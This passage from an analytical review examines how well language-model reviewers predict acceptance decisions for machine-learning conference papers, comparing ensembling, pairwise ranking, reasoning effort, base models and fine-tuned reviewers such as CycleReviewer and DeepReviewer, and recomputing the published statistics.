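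Averaging would also tend to produce a gain on rating error but not on ranking. Suppose the model's scores and the human scores have the same mean and a standard deviation of 1, and correlate at 0.30. The mean squared error of a single review is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.30 = 1.40. Averaging five reviews that correlate with each other at 0.5 lowers it to 0.60 + 1 − 0.60 = 1.00, a reduction of 29%, while the correlation with human scores rises only from 0.30 to 0.39. Most of the improvement in rating error comes from the scores moving closer to the mean, so it is weak evidence that a larger panel judges papers better. However, this movement toward the mean cannot explain the gain in decision accuracy.

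The simulated reviewers are probably less independent than separately sampled reviews, because the model writes each opinion with the earlier ones in its context. If the first simulated reviewer overlooks a flaw or misreads a result, the others may repeat the mistake. The model can also make later reviewers disagree just for variety. To test whether a panel in one output is better than separate runs, an experimenter could compare four simulated reviewers with four single-reviewer outputs of the same total length.

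### Comparing papers in pairs

Another way to combine many judgements is to have the model compare papers with each other. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,000 randomly chosen ICLR 2025 submissions. Each round paired the papers at random, and GPT-5-mini chose the better one in each of the 500 pairs. The model received at most the first ten pages of each paper.

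They turned the results into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each paper a strength θ. The probability that paper i beats paper j is

e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

Two papers of equal strength each win half the time, and a paper whose strength is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time. Fitting the model finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable. A win over a strong paper therefore counts for more than a win over a weak one.

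The AUC in the table below measures how well the ranking separates the 366 accepted papers from the 634 rejected ones. Each cost is a proportional share of the roughly $120 spent on the full experiment.

| Rounds | Comparisons | Approximate cost | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,500 | $15 | 0.652 |
| 10 | 5,000 | $30 | 0.686 |
| 20 | 10,000 | $60 | 0.701 |
| 30 | 15,000 | $90 | 0.705 |
| 40 | 20,000 | $120 | 0.708 |

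The returns from adding rounds of comparisons diminish quickly. Doubling the rounds from 5 to 10 raised AUC by 0.034, while doubling them from 20 to 40 raised it by only 0.007. More rounds reduce the noise from random pairings and sampling, but they don't remove any preference the model applies in every comparison, such as one for polished writing.

Pairwise ranking removes the problem of leniency because each comparison has exactly one winner. Its AUC of 0.708 comes from a full ranking, while the AI Scientist's AUCs seem to come from verdicts, so they are not directly comparable. If the strengths of accepted and rejected papers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.708 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 0.65 at the best cutoff. The balanced accuracy of the AI Scientist's final reviewer was 0.66 on its own sample of 2025 papers. The models and papers differ, but 40 comparisons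 per paper showed no sign of doing much better than five reviews and a meta-review.

The method also has practical limits. It needs a group of papers to compare and someone to decide what share of them to accept, and it gives authors no written feedback. Epstein and colleagues want conferences to use the ranking to identify borderline papers and assign extra human reviewers to them. They do not propose using it to make decisions.

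### What another review costs

Each added review takes about as much computation as the first, because the model must process the whole paper again. Papers in Zhu and colleagues' dataset average about 10,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. The AI Scientist's area-chair step adds less input because it leaves out the paper.

Four more reviews would add roughly $1 to $2 per paper at most, if the 25 to 50 cents that Lu and colleagues reported in 2024 covers a single review. For the 21,575 valid submissions to NeurIPS 2025, that would be about $22,000 to $43,000. The extra reviews would cost much less if the reported price already covers the five reviews and the meta-review. Newer models can also be cheaper. The comparisons by Epstein and colleagues cost about 0.6 cents each, although the model read parts of two papers and only had to name the winner.

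A developer who uses majority voting over five reviews can save money by stopping once three agree, because the remaining reviews cannot change the verdict. This takes an average of 3.3 reviews for a paper that the model would accept 90% of the time, and 4.1 for one that it would accept half the time. A meta-review does not allow this saving without changing the method, because any additional review could affect the area chair's decision.

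Extra reviews are most useful for papers near the acceptance threshold, but even there they change few decisions. Epstein and colleagues estimated this for human reviewers by removing one review at a time from papers that had at least four, and using a statistical model to predict whether the decision would change. The decision changed 2.4 percentage points more often for borderline papers than for others, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 4.5. They calculate that a conference with 30,000 submissions and 9,000 spare reviews would improve about 24 decisions by sending the spare reviews to papers the model ranks as borderline instead of to random papers. That may be too high, because their method counts every changed decision as an improvement, although an extra review can also turn a right decision into a wrong one.

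## Do reasoning models and longer thinking help?

Reasoning models may rank papers better than ordinary models, but there is no good evidence that having the same model think for longer brings its decisions closer to human ones. Some published experiments swap an ordinary model for a reasoning model, some have the same model think for longer, and some add prescribed steps such as a literature search. Most also change something else at the same time.

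Developers measure a model's thinking in reasoning tokens, the pieces of text it writes before it answers. When reviewing a paper, a model could use them to check a claimed improvement against the numbers in a table, or to reconsider whether a baseline is fair. The AI Scientist's prompt asks even ordinary models to reason first, so a comparison within that system is between shorter and longer thinking.

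### DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1

The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from Zhu and colleagues, who ran the AI Scientist's reviewer on several base models as baselines for their DeepReviewer. The models included DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. DeepSeek built both on the same pretrained network, so they differ only in their later training.

| | V3, ICLR 2024 | R1, ICLR 2024 | V3, ICLR 2025 | R1, ICLR 2025 |
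|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation with human ratings | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Better paper identified in a pair | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Mean absolute rating error | 1.79 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 1.81 |
| Accept-or-reject accuracy | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Papers reviewed (inferred) | 100 | 101 | 101 | 108 |
| Share of papers accepted (estimated) | 72% | 79% | 80% | 82% |

R1 ranked the papers better than V3 did in both years. The pairwise results also favor R1, but they come from the same scores, so they are not separate evidence. R1's accuracy was lower than V3's in 2024 and slightly higher in 2025. Over both years, V3 made the right decision on 48% of papers and R1 on 47%.

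The full test sets have 652 and 634 papers, but these baselines seem to cover only about 100 papers each. The unrounded accuracies match fractions with denominators near 100, such as 53/101 for R1 in 2024 and 46/108 in 2025. A Spearman correlation on 100 papers has a margin of error of almost ±0.2, so neither year's result is precise.

If the two models' scores are unrelated, pooling the two years gives a p-value of about 0.07 for R1's advantage in ranking. If the models reviewed largely the same papers and their scores correlate at 0.5, which is plausible, the p-value falls to about 0.01. The advantage is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

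The scores for separate aspects of a paper are less consistent. R1 ranked papers on contribution better than V3 did in both years. On soundness and presentation, V3 did better in 2024 and R1 did better in 2025.

Changing the system around the model may matter as much as adding reasoning. Zhu and colleagues also ran V3 in AgentReview, which simulates a discussion between reviewers. In that system, V3's correlation with human ratings was 0.35 on the 2024 papers, slightly above R1's 0.33 in the AI Scientist's reviewer, but only 0.12 on the 2025 papers.

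### Why better ranking did not bring better decisions

Both models accepted far too many papers. A reviewer that accepts four out of five papers will accept most of the ones humans rejected, even if it ranks all the papers sensibly.

The acceptance shares in the table come from the published accuracy and F1. Zhu and colleagues' F1 appears to be the average of two values, one for accepted papers and one for rejected papers. If a reviewer gets A accepted papers and R rejected papers right, and W papers wrong in total, this average is

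½ × [2A / (2A + W) + 2R / (2R + W)]

For R1 on the 2025 papers, A = 30, R = 16 and W = 62 give the published value of 0.416. Swapping A and R gives the same result, but R1 would then be worse than a coin toss on both groups, which is hard to reconcile with its ranking. V3's ratings also suggest leniency, averaging 6.76 in a separate test by Zhu and colleagues, while human ratings in their test sets average 5.33.

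If the 108 papers have the same acceptance rate as the full test set, R1 accepted about 30 of the 34 papers that humans accepted and about 58 of the 74 they rejected. Its balanced accuracy would be about 0.55, compared with 0.52 for V3. On the 2024 papers, the estimates are 0.56 for R1 and 0.59 for V3.

A stricter threshold would have helped R1 more than V3. Suppose each model had accepted only its highest-scoring 31% of the 2025 papers, the same share the conference accepted. If the scores are normally distributed and the conference's decisions follow the human ratings, R1's accuracy would be about 0.66 and V3's about 0.59. Rejecting every paper would still give a higher accuracy of 0.69, but R1's balanced accuracy would be about 0.60, compared with 0.52 for V3.

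Much newer models can also agree on how to rank papers but differ on how many to accept. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) tested twenty of them on papers submitted to ICLR 2027. On 57 papers, two versions of Claude Opus produced similar rankings (correlation 0.73), but the shares they accepted differed by 44 percentage points.

Guo also asked each model to estimate a paper's percentile among all submissions. On ICLR 2026 papers with known decisions, GPT-6 Astra's ratings on a four-point scale had an AUC of 0.51, no better than guessing, while its percentiles had an AUC of 0.72. A test of whether reasoning helps could therefore miss an improvement in ranking if it records only verdicts or coarse ratings.

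### o4-mini and GPT-4.1

The ablation by Yamada and colleagues seems to favor reasoning more strongly. Balanced accuracy, recomputed from the error rates, was 0.70 for the reasoning model o4-mini and 0.60 for GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model. OpenAI released both in April 2025, so comparing them is fairer than comparing o4-mini with the older GPT-4o.

GPT-4.1 was much stricter than o4-mini. By the counts inferred earlier, it accepted 22 of the 100 papers, while o4-mini accepted 59. This strictness gave GPT-4.1 a slightly higher plain accuracy.

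A difference in strictness does not seem to explain the whole gap. The measure d′, which should stay the same when only strictness changes, was 1.16 for o4-mini and 0.65 for GPT-4.1. When told to reject if unsure, o4-mini was nearly as strict as GPT-4.1, so the two can be compared more directly. With that instruction, o4-mini correctly accepted 20 of the 34 accepted papers, compared with GPT-4.1's 12, and wrongly accepted 12 of the 66 rejected papers, compared with GPT-4.1's 10.

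This is still weak evidence because there are so few papers. The p-value for the difference in balanced accuracy between the base versions is about 0.055 if the two models' errors overlap as much as possible, and about 0.2 if they overlap as little as possible.

The comparison also cannot show that reasoning caused the difference, because the two models may differ in size, training data and how OpenAI trained them to follow instructions. V3 and R1 have more in common, and in that pair the reasoning model did better on the ranking but not on the decisions.

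### Nine open-weight models

A larger study found no consistent advantage for reasoning models. Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, gave nine open-weight models the full text of papers, mostly from machine-learning conferences, and compared the models' scores with human scores. The mean absolute error ranged from 2.13 to 3.13 points for the four reasoning models and from 2.48 to 3.38 for the five models they group as dense.

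OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, both reasoning models, had the lowest errors. But Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, also a reasoning model, had a larger error than Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B, two models in the dense group. Comparing the reasoning models with the dense group also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because two of the dense models, Qwen3-32B and Nvidia's Nemotron Super, can produce long chains of thought too.

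Two of the nine models are more closely matched, because DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B by training Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on text written by R1. The distilled model's error was 3.13, compared with 3.38 for the original Llama model. However, all nine models scored papers far too generously, with averages between 7.56 and 8.98 out of 10, so the distilled model's error could be lower simply because it gave slightly lower scores.

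Akella and colleagues suggest that reasoning models have little advantage here because their training concentrates on fields such as math and coding, where answers can be checked. In that training, a chain of thought earns no reward if it reaches a wrong answer. Two human committees often disagree about whether a paper deserves acceptance, so developers have no equally reliable signal for training models to judge papers.

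### Raising the effort setting

Many reasoning models have an effort setting that controls how much reasoning they do. Researchers can test the effect of longer reasoning by changing this setting while keeping the model, the prompt and the papers the same.

Guo made a small check of this kind with Claude Opus 5.5, which gave the same rating at medium effort as at a much higher setting on 21 of 24 papers. Most of this agreement could be due to chance, because the model rated 21 of the 24 papers a 2 at the higher setting. If medium effort had assigned the same mix of ratings at random, the two settings would still have agreed on about 19 papers. The check also didn't compare the ratings with human decisions, so we can't tell from it which setting agrees with them better.

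Experimenters cannot tell how much a model reasoned from the name of its effort setting. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, ran five language models at low effort on 150 ICLR 2027 submissions. When asked for a rating alone, four of the five models used a median of zero reasoning tokens, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used a median of 166. A study could therefore describe its reviewer as a reasoning model even though the model did no reasoning on most papers. Such studies should report token counts as well as the effort setting.

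Leysen and colleagues also compared rating a paper directly with writing a review first, which is another way to make a model work through a paper before scoring it. They measured how far the rating moved when they changed only the section where authors state how they used AI, not how well the rating agreed with human decisions.

Writing a review first made the models less sensitive to a statement about the authors' use of AI. When told that an AI agent had run the research, all five models gave a smaller average penalty after writing a review than when they rated the paper directly. Gemini 3.8 Flash took 4.12 points on a 10-point scale off a paper described as written entirely by AI when rating it directly, but only 0.51 points after writing a review. This may be a benefit, since one sentence about the authors' tools should not outweigh the rest of the paper.

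Writing a review first did not always make the ratings more consistent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave a different rating on a second run for 6% of papers when it rated them directly and for at least 10% when it wrote a review first.

Grading mathematical proofs provides a cleaner test of effort. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro graded 200 proofs at its default setting and again at high effort. Reasoning rose from about 2,400 tokens per proof to about 10,400, and the total cost rose from $7.07 to $28.61. Agreement on which proofs should pass was 0.84 both times. Ten decisions changed, but the improvements and new errors canceled out. Higher effort is unlikely to change agreement by more than about 3 points in either direction.

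More effort did help OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose agreement rose from 0.72 at minimal effort to 0.84 at the highest setting in the comparison. The first few thousand reasoning tokens may bring most of the benefit, since Gemini was already using 2,400 tokens at its default setting, while gpt-oss-120b started from very little. If paper reviewing follows the same pattern, raising effort from almost nothing could help, but raising it further might not. These results may not apply to papers, though, because a proof is either valid or not.

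### An ablation that changed the prompt too

Akella and colleagues set reasoning effort to high for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Next when reviewing papers, but they also raised the output limit from about 8,000 tokens to 36,000 and added scoring instructions to the prompt at the same time. Under those instructions, most papers, even good ones, should score between 4 and 7, and only 5% deserve 8 or more.

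| Model | Papers | Mean absolute error before | After | Root mean squared error before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 339 | 1.88 | 1.13 | 2.34 | 1.55 |
| Qwen3-Next | 976 | 2.78 | 1.85 | 3.09 | 2.23 |

The errors fell substantially, most of all for papers that human reviewers had scored poorly. The scoring instructions alone could explain this, since they told two overly generous models to give lower scores. Akella and colleagues credit the instructions with the improvement and say that they did not measure the effect of reasoning effort separately. They also write that the change did not improve alignment with human judgements.

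The fall in error is weak evidence that the model's judgement improved. Qwen3-Next overrated almost every paper, by about 2.8 points on average. Subtracting 2.8 from each of its original scores would have cut the root mean squared error, which gives large errors more weight, from 3.09 to about 1.3. That is a bigger improvement than the new prompt and extra thinking achieved together, and it would not have changed the ranking of the papers.

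Running each model with the old and new prompts, at default and high effort, would separate the two changes. The experimenters should compare rank correlations, because a model that thinks longer may simply find more faults and score every paper lower.

### DeepReviewer's three modes

Zhu and colleagues tested a different kind of longer thinking, in which the model follows a fixed sequence of steps. Their fine-tuned reviewer, DeepReviewer, has three modes, and the user selects one by instruction:

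| Mode | Steps before the final assessment | Approximate output |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | None | 3,000 tokens |
| Standard | Simulated reviewers, then a check of their comments against the paper | 8,000 tokens |
| Best | A literature search and novelty analysis, then the Standard steps | 14,500 tokens |

Zhu and colleagues report that all their measures improved steadily from Fast to Best. The Spearman correlation with human ratings rose from 0.326 to 0.355, which they describe as an 8.97% increase. Best produced almost five times as much output as Fast for this absolute gain of 0.029.

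An increase this small could easily be due to chance. Each correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.07, as in the test of simulated reviewers. The margin on the difference is smaller because the modes reviewed the same papers, but its size depends on how strongly their scores correlate. If the Fast and Best scores correlate at 0.8, the difference has a margin of about ±0.045 and a p-value of about 0.2. The scores would have to correlate above roughly 0.92 for the increase to be significant at the conventional 0.05 level. Improvement on every measure adds only a little support, since the measures overlap.

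Even a reliable gain would not show that length caused it. In Best mode, the model writes questions about the paper's novelty, searches the research-paper database Semantic Scholar, and uses another system, OpenScholar, to summarize the results. The final assessment can therefore draw on information from outside the paper. Standard mode adds simulated reviewers and a verification step, either of which might help on its own.

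The modes also differ in their training data. Zhu and colleagues made the examples for each mode by cutting steps out of the same full reasoning path, so in Fast mode the model learned to give an assessment without the analysis that led to it. A model trained only to give short reviews might do better than Fast mode, which would make the benefit of the extra steps look smaller.

Two further runs would help separate these effects. Giving Fast mode the literature search results would show what the outside information contributes. Running Best mode with the search results replaced by an equally long summary of the paper would show whether extra text helps when it contains nothing new. Developers also need a comparison that uses equal numbers of tokens, because 14,500 tokens is enough for nearly five Fast reviews, and averaging those might improve the ranking just as much.

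Such tests need far more papers than the published tests used. Detecting an increase of 0.03 in rank correlation with 80% probability would take about 3,000 papers if the two versions' scores correlate at 0.8. Detecting an increase of 0.10, like R1's over V3 on the 2024 papers, would take about 700 if the scores correlate at 0.5. Enough papers are available, since Zhu and colleagues collected nearly 10,000 from ICLR 2025 alone. However, a fair test would have to use papers that the model had not seen in training.

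## How much depends on the base model and on fine-tuning?

The choice of base model affects a reviewer's agreement with human decisions more than most added steps do. Models given the same papers and prompt produce very different scores, and they vary in how well they separate accepted papers from rejected ones. Fine-tuning on human reviews brings a model's scores and acceptance rate close to the human ones, but there is much less evidence that it also improves the model's ranking of papers.

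### One reviewer, five base models

In the 2026 ablation by Yamada and colleagues, replacing GPT-4o with o4-mini raised recomputed balanced accuracy by 16 points, while combining five reviews added 4.5 points. Zhu and colleagues also compared base models, running the AI Scientist's reviewer on five of them. The table includes the V3 and R1 results discussed earlier.

| Base model | Spearman correlation, ICLR 2024 | Spearman correlation, ICLR 2025 | Mean absolute rating error, 2024 | Mean absolute rating error, 2025 |
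|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.04 | −0.02 | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.07 | 0.26 | 1.87 | 1.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 1.79 | 1.84 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 1.73 | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 1.65 | 1.81 |

Each correlation seems to be based on only 50 to 110 papers, so the margin of error is about ±0.2 or more, which is too large to distinguish most of these models. The gap of about 0.3 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and R1 is less likely to be due to chance, since it appears in both years.

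Claude 3.5 Sonnet also had the lowest rating error of the five models in both years, although it ranked the papers no better than random. Choosing a base model by rating error would therefore have meant choosing the one that was worst at telling papers apart.

### Six models on 504 papers from ICLR 2026

In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a larger sample. They gave six models the same prompt and had them review 504 ICLR 2026 papers, 12 accepted and 12 rejected from each of 21 subject areas. They chose models with a knowledge cutoff before 2026 so that none could have learned the decisions in training.

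| Base model | Mean score (1 to 10) | Standard deviation between repeated reviews of a paper |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 1.24 |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.12 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 8.02 | 0.49 |

The choice of model affected scores far more than the wording of the prompt. The most lenient model scored the papers 4.5 points higher on average than the strictest. Removing the rating scale, the review criteria and other instructions from Claude Sonnet 4.6's prompt raised its average score on a subset of papers by only about 0.4 points.

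Macharla Vasu and colleagues count a score above 4.5 as an acceptance. At that threshold, Qwen3 VL and Gemma 3 accept almost every paper, while GPT-5.5 probably rejects most of them. Replacing either of the first two models with GPT-5.5 without changing the threshold would therefore probably turn most acceptances into rejections, even if the models ranked the papers identically.

Differences in leniency have to be removed before comparing how well the models distinguish accepted papers from rejected ones. The team did this for three models with Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts each score into a probability of acceptance. They used five-fold cross-validation, so each paper's probability came from a curve fitted to other papers. They then calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection).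 Lower is better, and giving every paper a probability of 0.5 scores 0.250. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.215, Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.238 and GPT-5.5 0.243.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues report an AUC only for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.71, with a margin of error of about ±0.05 on this many papers. The AUCs of Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 can be estimated from their Brier scores. The share of the baseline's error that a model removes is roughly the squared correlation between its predictions and the decisions. Sonnet removes 0.035 of the baseline's 0.250, or 14%, so its correlation is about 0.37. If the scores of accepted and rejected papers follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to an AUC of 0.72, close to the published figure. The same calculation gives about 0.62 for Gemini and 0.59 for GPT-5.5.

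These three models differ in discrimination by more than sampling error would normally produce. Part of the difference may come from how they use the scale. GPT-5.5 gave two rewritten versions of the same paper an identical score about 70% of the time, and a model that gives most papers a 3 or a 4 leaves many pairs tied. Gemini 3.5 Flash's score for the same paper, by contrast, varies a lot from run to run. Averaging several reviews should therefore help Gemini more than Sonnet, so the value of an ensemble also depends on the base model.

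An AUC of about 0.7 is common among recent reviewers. GPT-5-mini reached 0.708 in the pairwise ranking by Epstein and colleagues, and GPT-6 Astra reached 0.72 in Guo's test when it estimated percentiles. The papers and methods differ, so these results don't prove that there is a ceiling, but newer and larger models have not clearly outperformed older and cheaper ones on this task.

### Confident wording

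*Style over Substance?* mainly tested whether a paper's wording affects its score. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in a confident style and in a cautious one. It was told to leave the scientific content unchanged, and automated checks suggest that it mostly did.

All six reviewers tended to score the confident version of a paper higher than the cautious one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the three tested against human decisions, scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the cautious version higher for 6%. It accepted 21.0% of papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their cautious version. Its decisions changed this often partly because its average score is close to the acceptance threshold of 4.5. Qwen3 VL scored the confident version higher for 36% of papers and the cautious version higher for 10%, but its decisions almost never changed because nearly all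 its scores were far above the threshold.

If accepted papers tend to be written more confidently, a preference for confident writing could raise agreement without better judgement. Sensitivity to polish could do the same. Macharla Vasu and colleagues did not test whether accepted papers are written more confidently, so we don't know how much of Sonnet's 0.71 comes from wording.

### Why an alignment score rewards average scores

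Macharla Vasu and colleagues also report a score alignment, on which Claude Sonnet 4.6 appears to beat human reviewers. They rescale all scores to run from 0 to 1 and calculate

1 − |reviewer's score − human score|

Sonnet's alignment with the human score is 0.882, above the human baseline of 0.835. GPT-5.5 (0.811) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (0.791) are below the baseline. The human score is the mean score from all but one of a paper's human reviewers, and the baseline compares the remaining reviewer's score with that mean.

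Consider a reviewer that doesn't read the papers and gives each one the average human score. Its error on a paper is simply that paper's distance from the average. Now consider a reviewer that does read them. Suppose that its average is also right, its scores have a standard deviation of s, the human scores have a standard deviation of σ, and the two correlate at c. The variance of its error is

σ² + s² − 2cσs

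This is smaller than σ², the variance for a reviewer that gives every paper the same score, only if s is less than 2cσ. At a correlation of 0.4, a reviewer must keep the spread of its scores below 80% of the human spread to beat that baseline. If it spreads its scores as widely as people do, its typical error is about 10% larger than the baseline's. With the best possible spread, 0.4σ, its error is only 8% smaller. The measure therefore strongly favors scores near the middle and gives very little credit for knowing which papers are better.

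The published human baseline allows a rough estimate of the alignment that the constant guess, which gives every paper the average score, would reach here. If each paper had four human reviews and any two of them correlated at between 0.14 (which Lu and colleagues found for ICLR) and 0.35, the constant guess would reach 0.87 to 0.90. Sonnet's 0.882 falls inside that range.

The human baseline is low because a single person's score is noisy. ICLR 2026 reviewers also had to choose among 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, which pushes individual scores further from any average, while the models could give any whole number from 1 to 10. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash would align better after changes that involve no judgement, such as adding a constant to GPT-5.5's scores or shrinking Gemini's towards the mean.

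### Orals, posters and rejections

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compared three other models on ICLR 2026 papers. The sample included 100 orals (the few accepted papers chosen for talks), 100 posters and 100 rejected papers, matched by topic so that a model could not separate the groups by subject. Each model reviewed every paper once with the same instructions.

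| Reviewer | Median score, accepted | Median score, rejected | AUC (recomputed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 4 | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 8 | 6 | 0.69 |
| Mean of the human reviewers | 6 | 4 | 0.92 |

The AUCs in the table are the published Mann–Whitney U statistics divided by the number of pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper. The stated 200 accepted and 100 rejected papers would give 20,000 pairs, and Claude's U of 3,753 would mean that the accepted paper scored higher in only 19% of them. The statistics and their p-values are consistent with each other if the tests used 100 accepted and 50 rejected papers, so the table assumes those numbers.

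At that sample size, each model's AUC has a margin of error of roughly ±0.08, so the models' ranking is uncertain. The human figure isn't a fair target for the models, because the human ratings helped determine the decisions.

The models differ much more clearly in leniency. Gemini rated papers significantly higher than the human reviewers did, whether the papers were rejected or accepted as posters or orals. It gave at least half of the rejected papers a 6 or higher, where 6 means marginally above the acceptance threshold on the prompt's scale. GPT-5.4 and Claude did not differ significantly from the human reviewers on rejected papers or posters, but they rated orals lower.

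None of the three models distinguished orals from posters, though the human ratings separated them easily. So the large share of orals in the sample (half of the accepted papers, compared with 4% at the conference) probably did little to inflate the models' AUCs. But the models may have read revised versions of the accepted papers, which could have inflated the AUCs. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez removed decision information from the PDFs before the models read them, which suggests that the accepted papers were final versions.

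GPT-5.4's scores were close to the human scores in this comparison, while the slightly newer GPT-5.5 was the strictest of the six models on the 504 papers. The two prompts differed in tone and rating scale, and the one for the 504 papers included an instruction not to give vague sections the benefit of the doubt. Leniency seems to depend on both the model and its prompt, so a developer should measure it for each combination.

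Results from ICLR 2026 may also not carry over to other years, because that year was unusual. According to *PaperScorer* (2026), a study of models trained to predict ICLR decisions, the conference cut its rebuttal process short and did not let reviewers raise their scores. The gap between the average ratings of accepted and rejected papers was the smallest of the years the study covers.

Two tests that compared base models add little evidence because they are very small. Epstein and colleagues had four models rank 20 papers through pairwise comparisons and checked how many of the ten papers nearest the acceptance boundary each model identified. GPT-5 found about eight, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet about seven, and DeepSeek-V3 about five, the number expected from random selection. Random selection has a 9% chance of finding at least seven, and GPT-5 led the next two models by only one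 paper. *More Than Mimicking Reviewers* (2026) tested several 2026 models on 15 papers, ten of them accepted. The best accuracy from the paper alone was 0.667, the same as accepting all 15 would give.

### How the developers trained CycleReviewer and DeepReviewer

Developers can train out a base model's unwanted habits. *CycleResearcher* includes a fine-tuned reviewer, CycleReviewer, that grades papers written by another model. The team collected 4,991 ICLR 2024 papers with more than 16,000 human reviews, and used 4,189 of the papers for training. They fine-tuned Mistral-Large-2, an open-weight model with 123 billion parameters, for 12 passes over the training papers. They used a form of low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

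CycleReviewer was trained to write a whole panel's reviews for each paper, ordered from most critical to most favorable, followed by a senior reviewer's decision. Its overall score is the average of the panel's scores.

Zhu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on CycleReviewer, used more data for DeepReviewer and had other models rewrite it. For each of 13,378 papers from ICLR 2024 and 2025, language models generated questions about the paper's novelty and answered them from a literature search. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B then combined the human reviews with the authors' replies and turned the criticisms into concrete suggestions. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking checked the comments against the paper, and Qwen wrote a new meta-review from the results. The team trained Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 to reproduce the whole sequence and the final scores, this time adjusting all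 the model's weights.

The rewritten reviews draw on the authors' replies, so they can contain experimental results that were not in the submitted paper. A model trained on these reviews might learn to invent such results. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that their synthetic data may miss some of the complexity of real reviewing.

### CycleReviewer's own test

On 782 held-out ICLR 2024 papers, the 123-billion-parameter CycleReviewer had a decision accuracy of 74.2%, compared with 75.4% for individual human reviewers. Six prompted models, run with the AI Scientist's one-shot reviews, self-reflection and ensembling, had accuracies between 45% and 53%.

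The prompted models were a weak baseline. A reviewer that gives every paper the same verdict and has an accuracy of p gets an F1, averaged over the two classes, of p/(1 + p). GPT-4o's accuracy was 0.526, for which the formula gives 0.345, the same as its published F1. GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet match the formula almost as closely, so all four models must have given nearly all the papers the same verdict. A score threshold could have improved them considerably, as it did in the 2024 AI Scientist tests, so the lead of more than 20 points over them reflects both better judgement and a correction of leniency.

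In the paper's results table, CycleReviewer's ratings have a mean absolute error of 0.92, compared with 1.16 for individual human reviewers. This is a 21% reduction, smaller than the 26.89% given in the abstract.

### Results on DeepReview-Bench

Zhu and colleagues compared DeepReviewer with CycleReviewer models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on DeepReview-Bench, a benchmark of 1,286 papers they had set aside (652 from ICLR 2024 and 634 from ICLR 2025). The balanced accuracies and acceptance rates in the table below are estimated from the published accuracy and F1, as they were for R1 and V3.

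| | CycleReviewer 8B | CycleReviewer 70B | DeepReviewer 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ICLR 2024 (44% accepted)** | | | |
| Accuracy | 0.635 | 0.630 | 0.641 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Share of papers accepted | 13% | 19% | 39% |
| Spearman correlation | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Mean squared rating error | 2.89 | 2.49 | 1.31 |
| **ICLR 2025 (31% accepted)** | | | |
| Accuracy | 0.678 | 0.678 | 0.688 |
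| Balanced accuracy | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Share of papers accepted | 17% | 19% | 28% |
| Spearman correlation | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Mean squared rating error | 2.45 | 2.43 | 1.34 |

On the 2025 papers, DeepReviewer's accuracy of 0.688 is no better than rejecting every paper, which scores 0.689. On the 2024 papers, it beats that rule by about 8 points. Its balanced accuracy of 0.62 shows that it learned something, but the evidence for DeepReviewer has to come from its rating error and ranking, not its plain accuracy.

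The ranking results differ between the years. On the 2024 papers, DeepReviewer's correlation with human ratings is only 0.02 higher than that of the larger CycleReviewer, well within sampling error. DeepReviewer had higher balanced accuracy that year, but it was also less strict, and d′, which does not depend on strictness, is about 0.7 for both. On the 2025 papers, DeepReviewer's correlation is 0.14 higher, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.01 even without pairing the papers).

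Training data could explain that pattern. DeepReviewer was trained on 4,131 papers from ICLR 2024 and 9,247 from ICLR 2025, while CycleReviewer was trained only on papers from 2024. DeepReviewer's advantage appears in 2025. Retraining CycleReviewer on both years, or DeepReviewer on 2024 alone, would show how much of the advantage comes from the 2025 papers and how much from DeepReviewer's elaborate reasoning steps.

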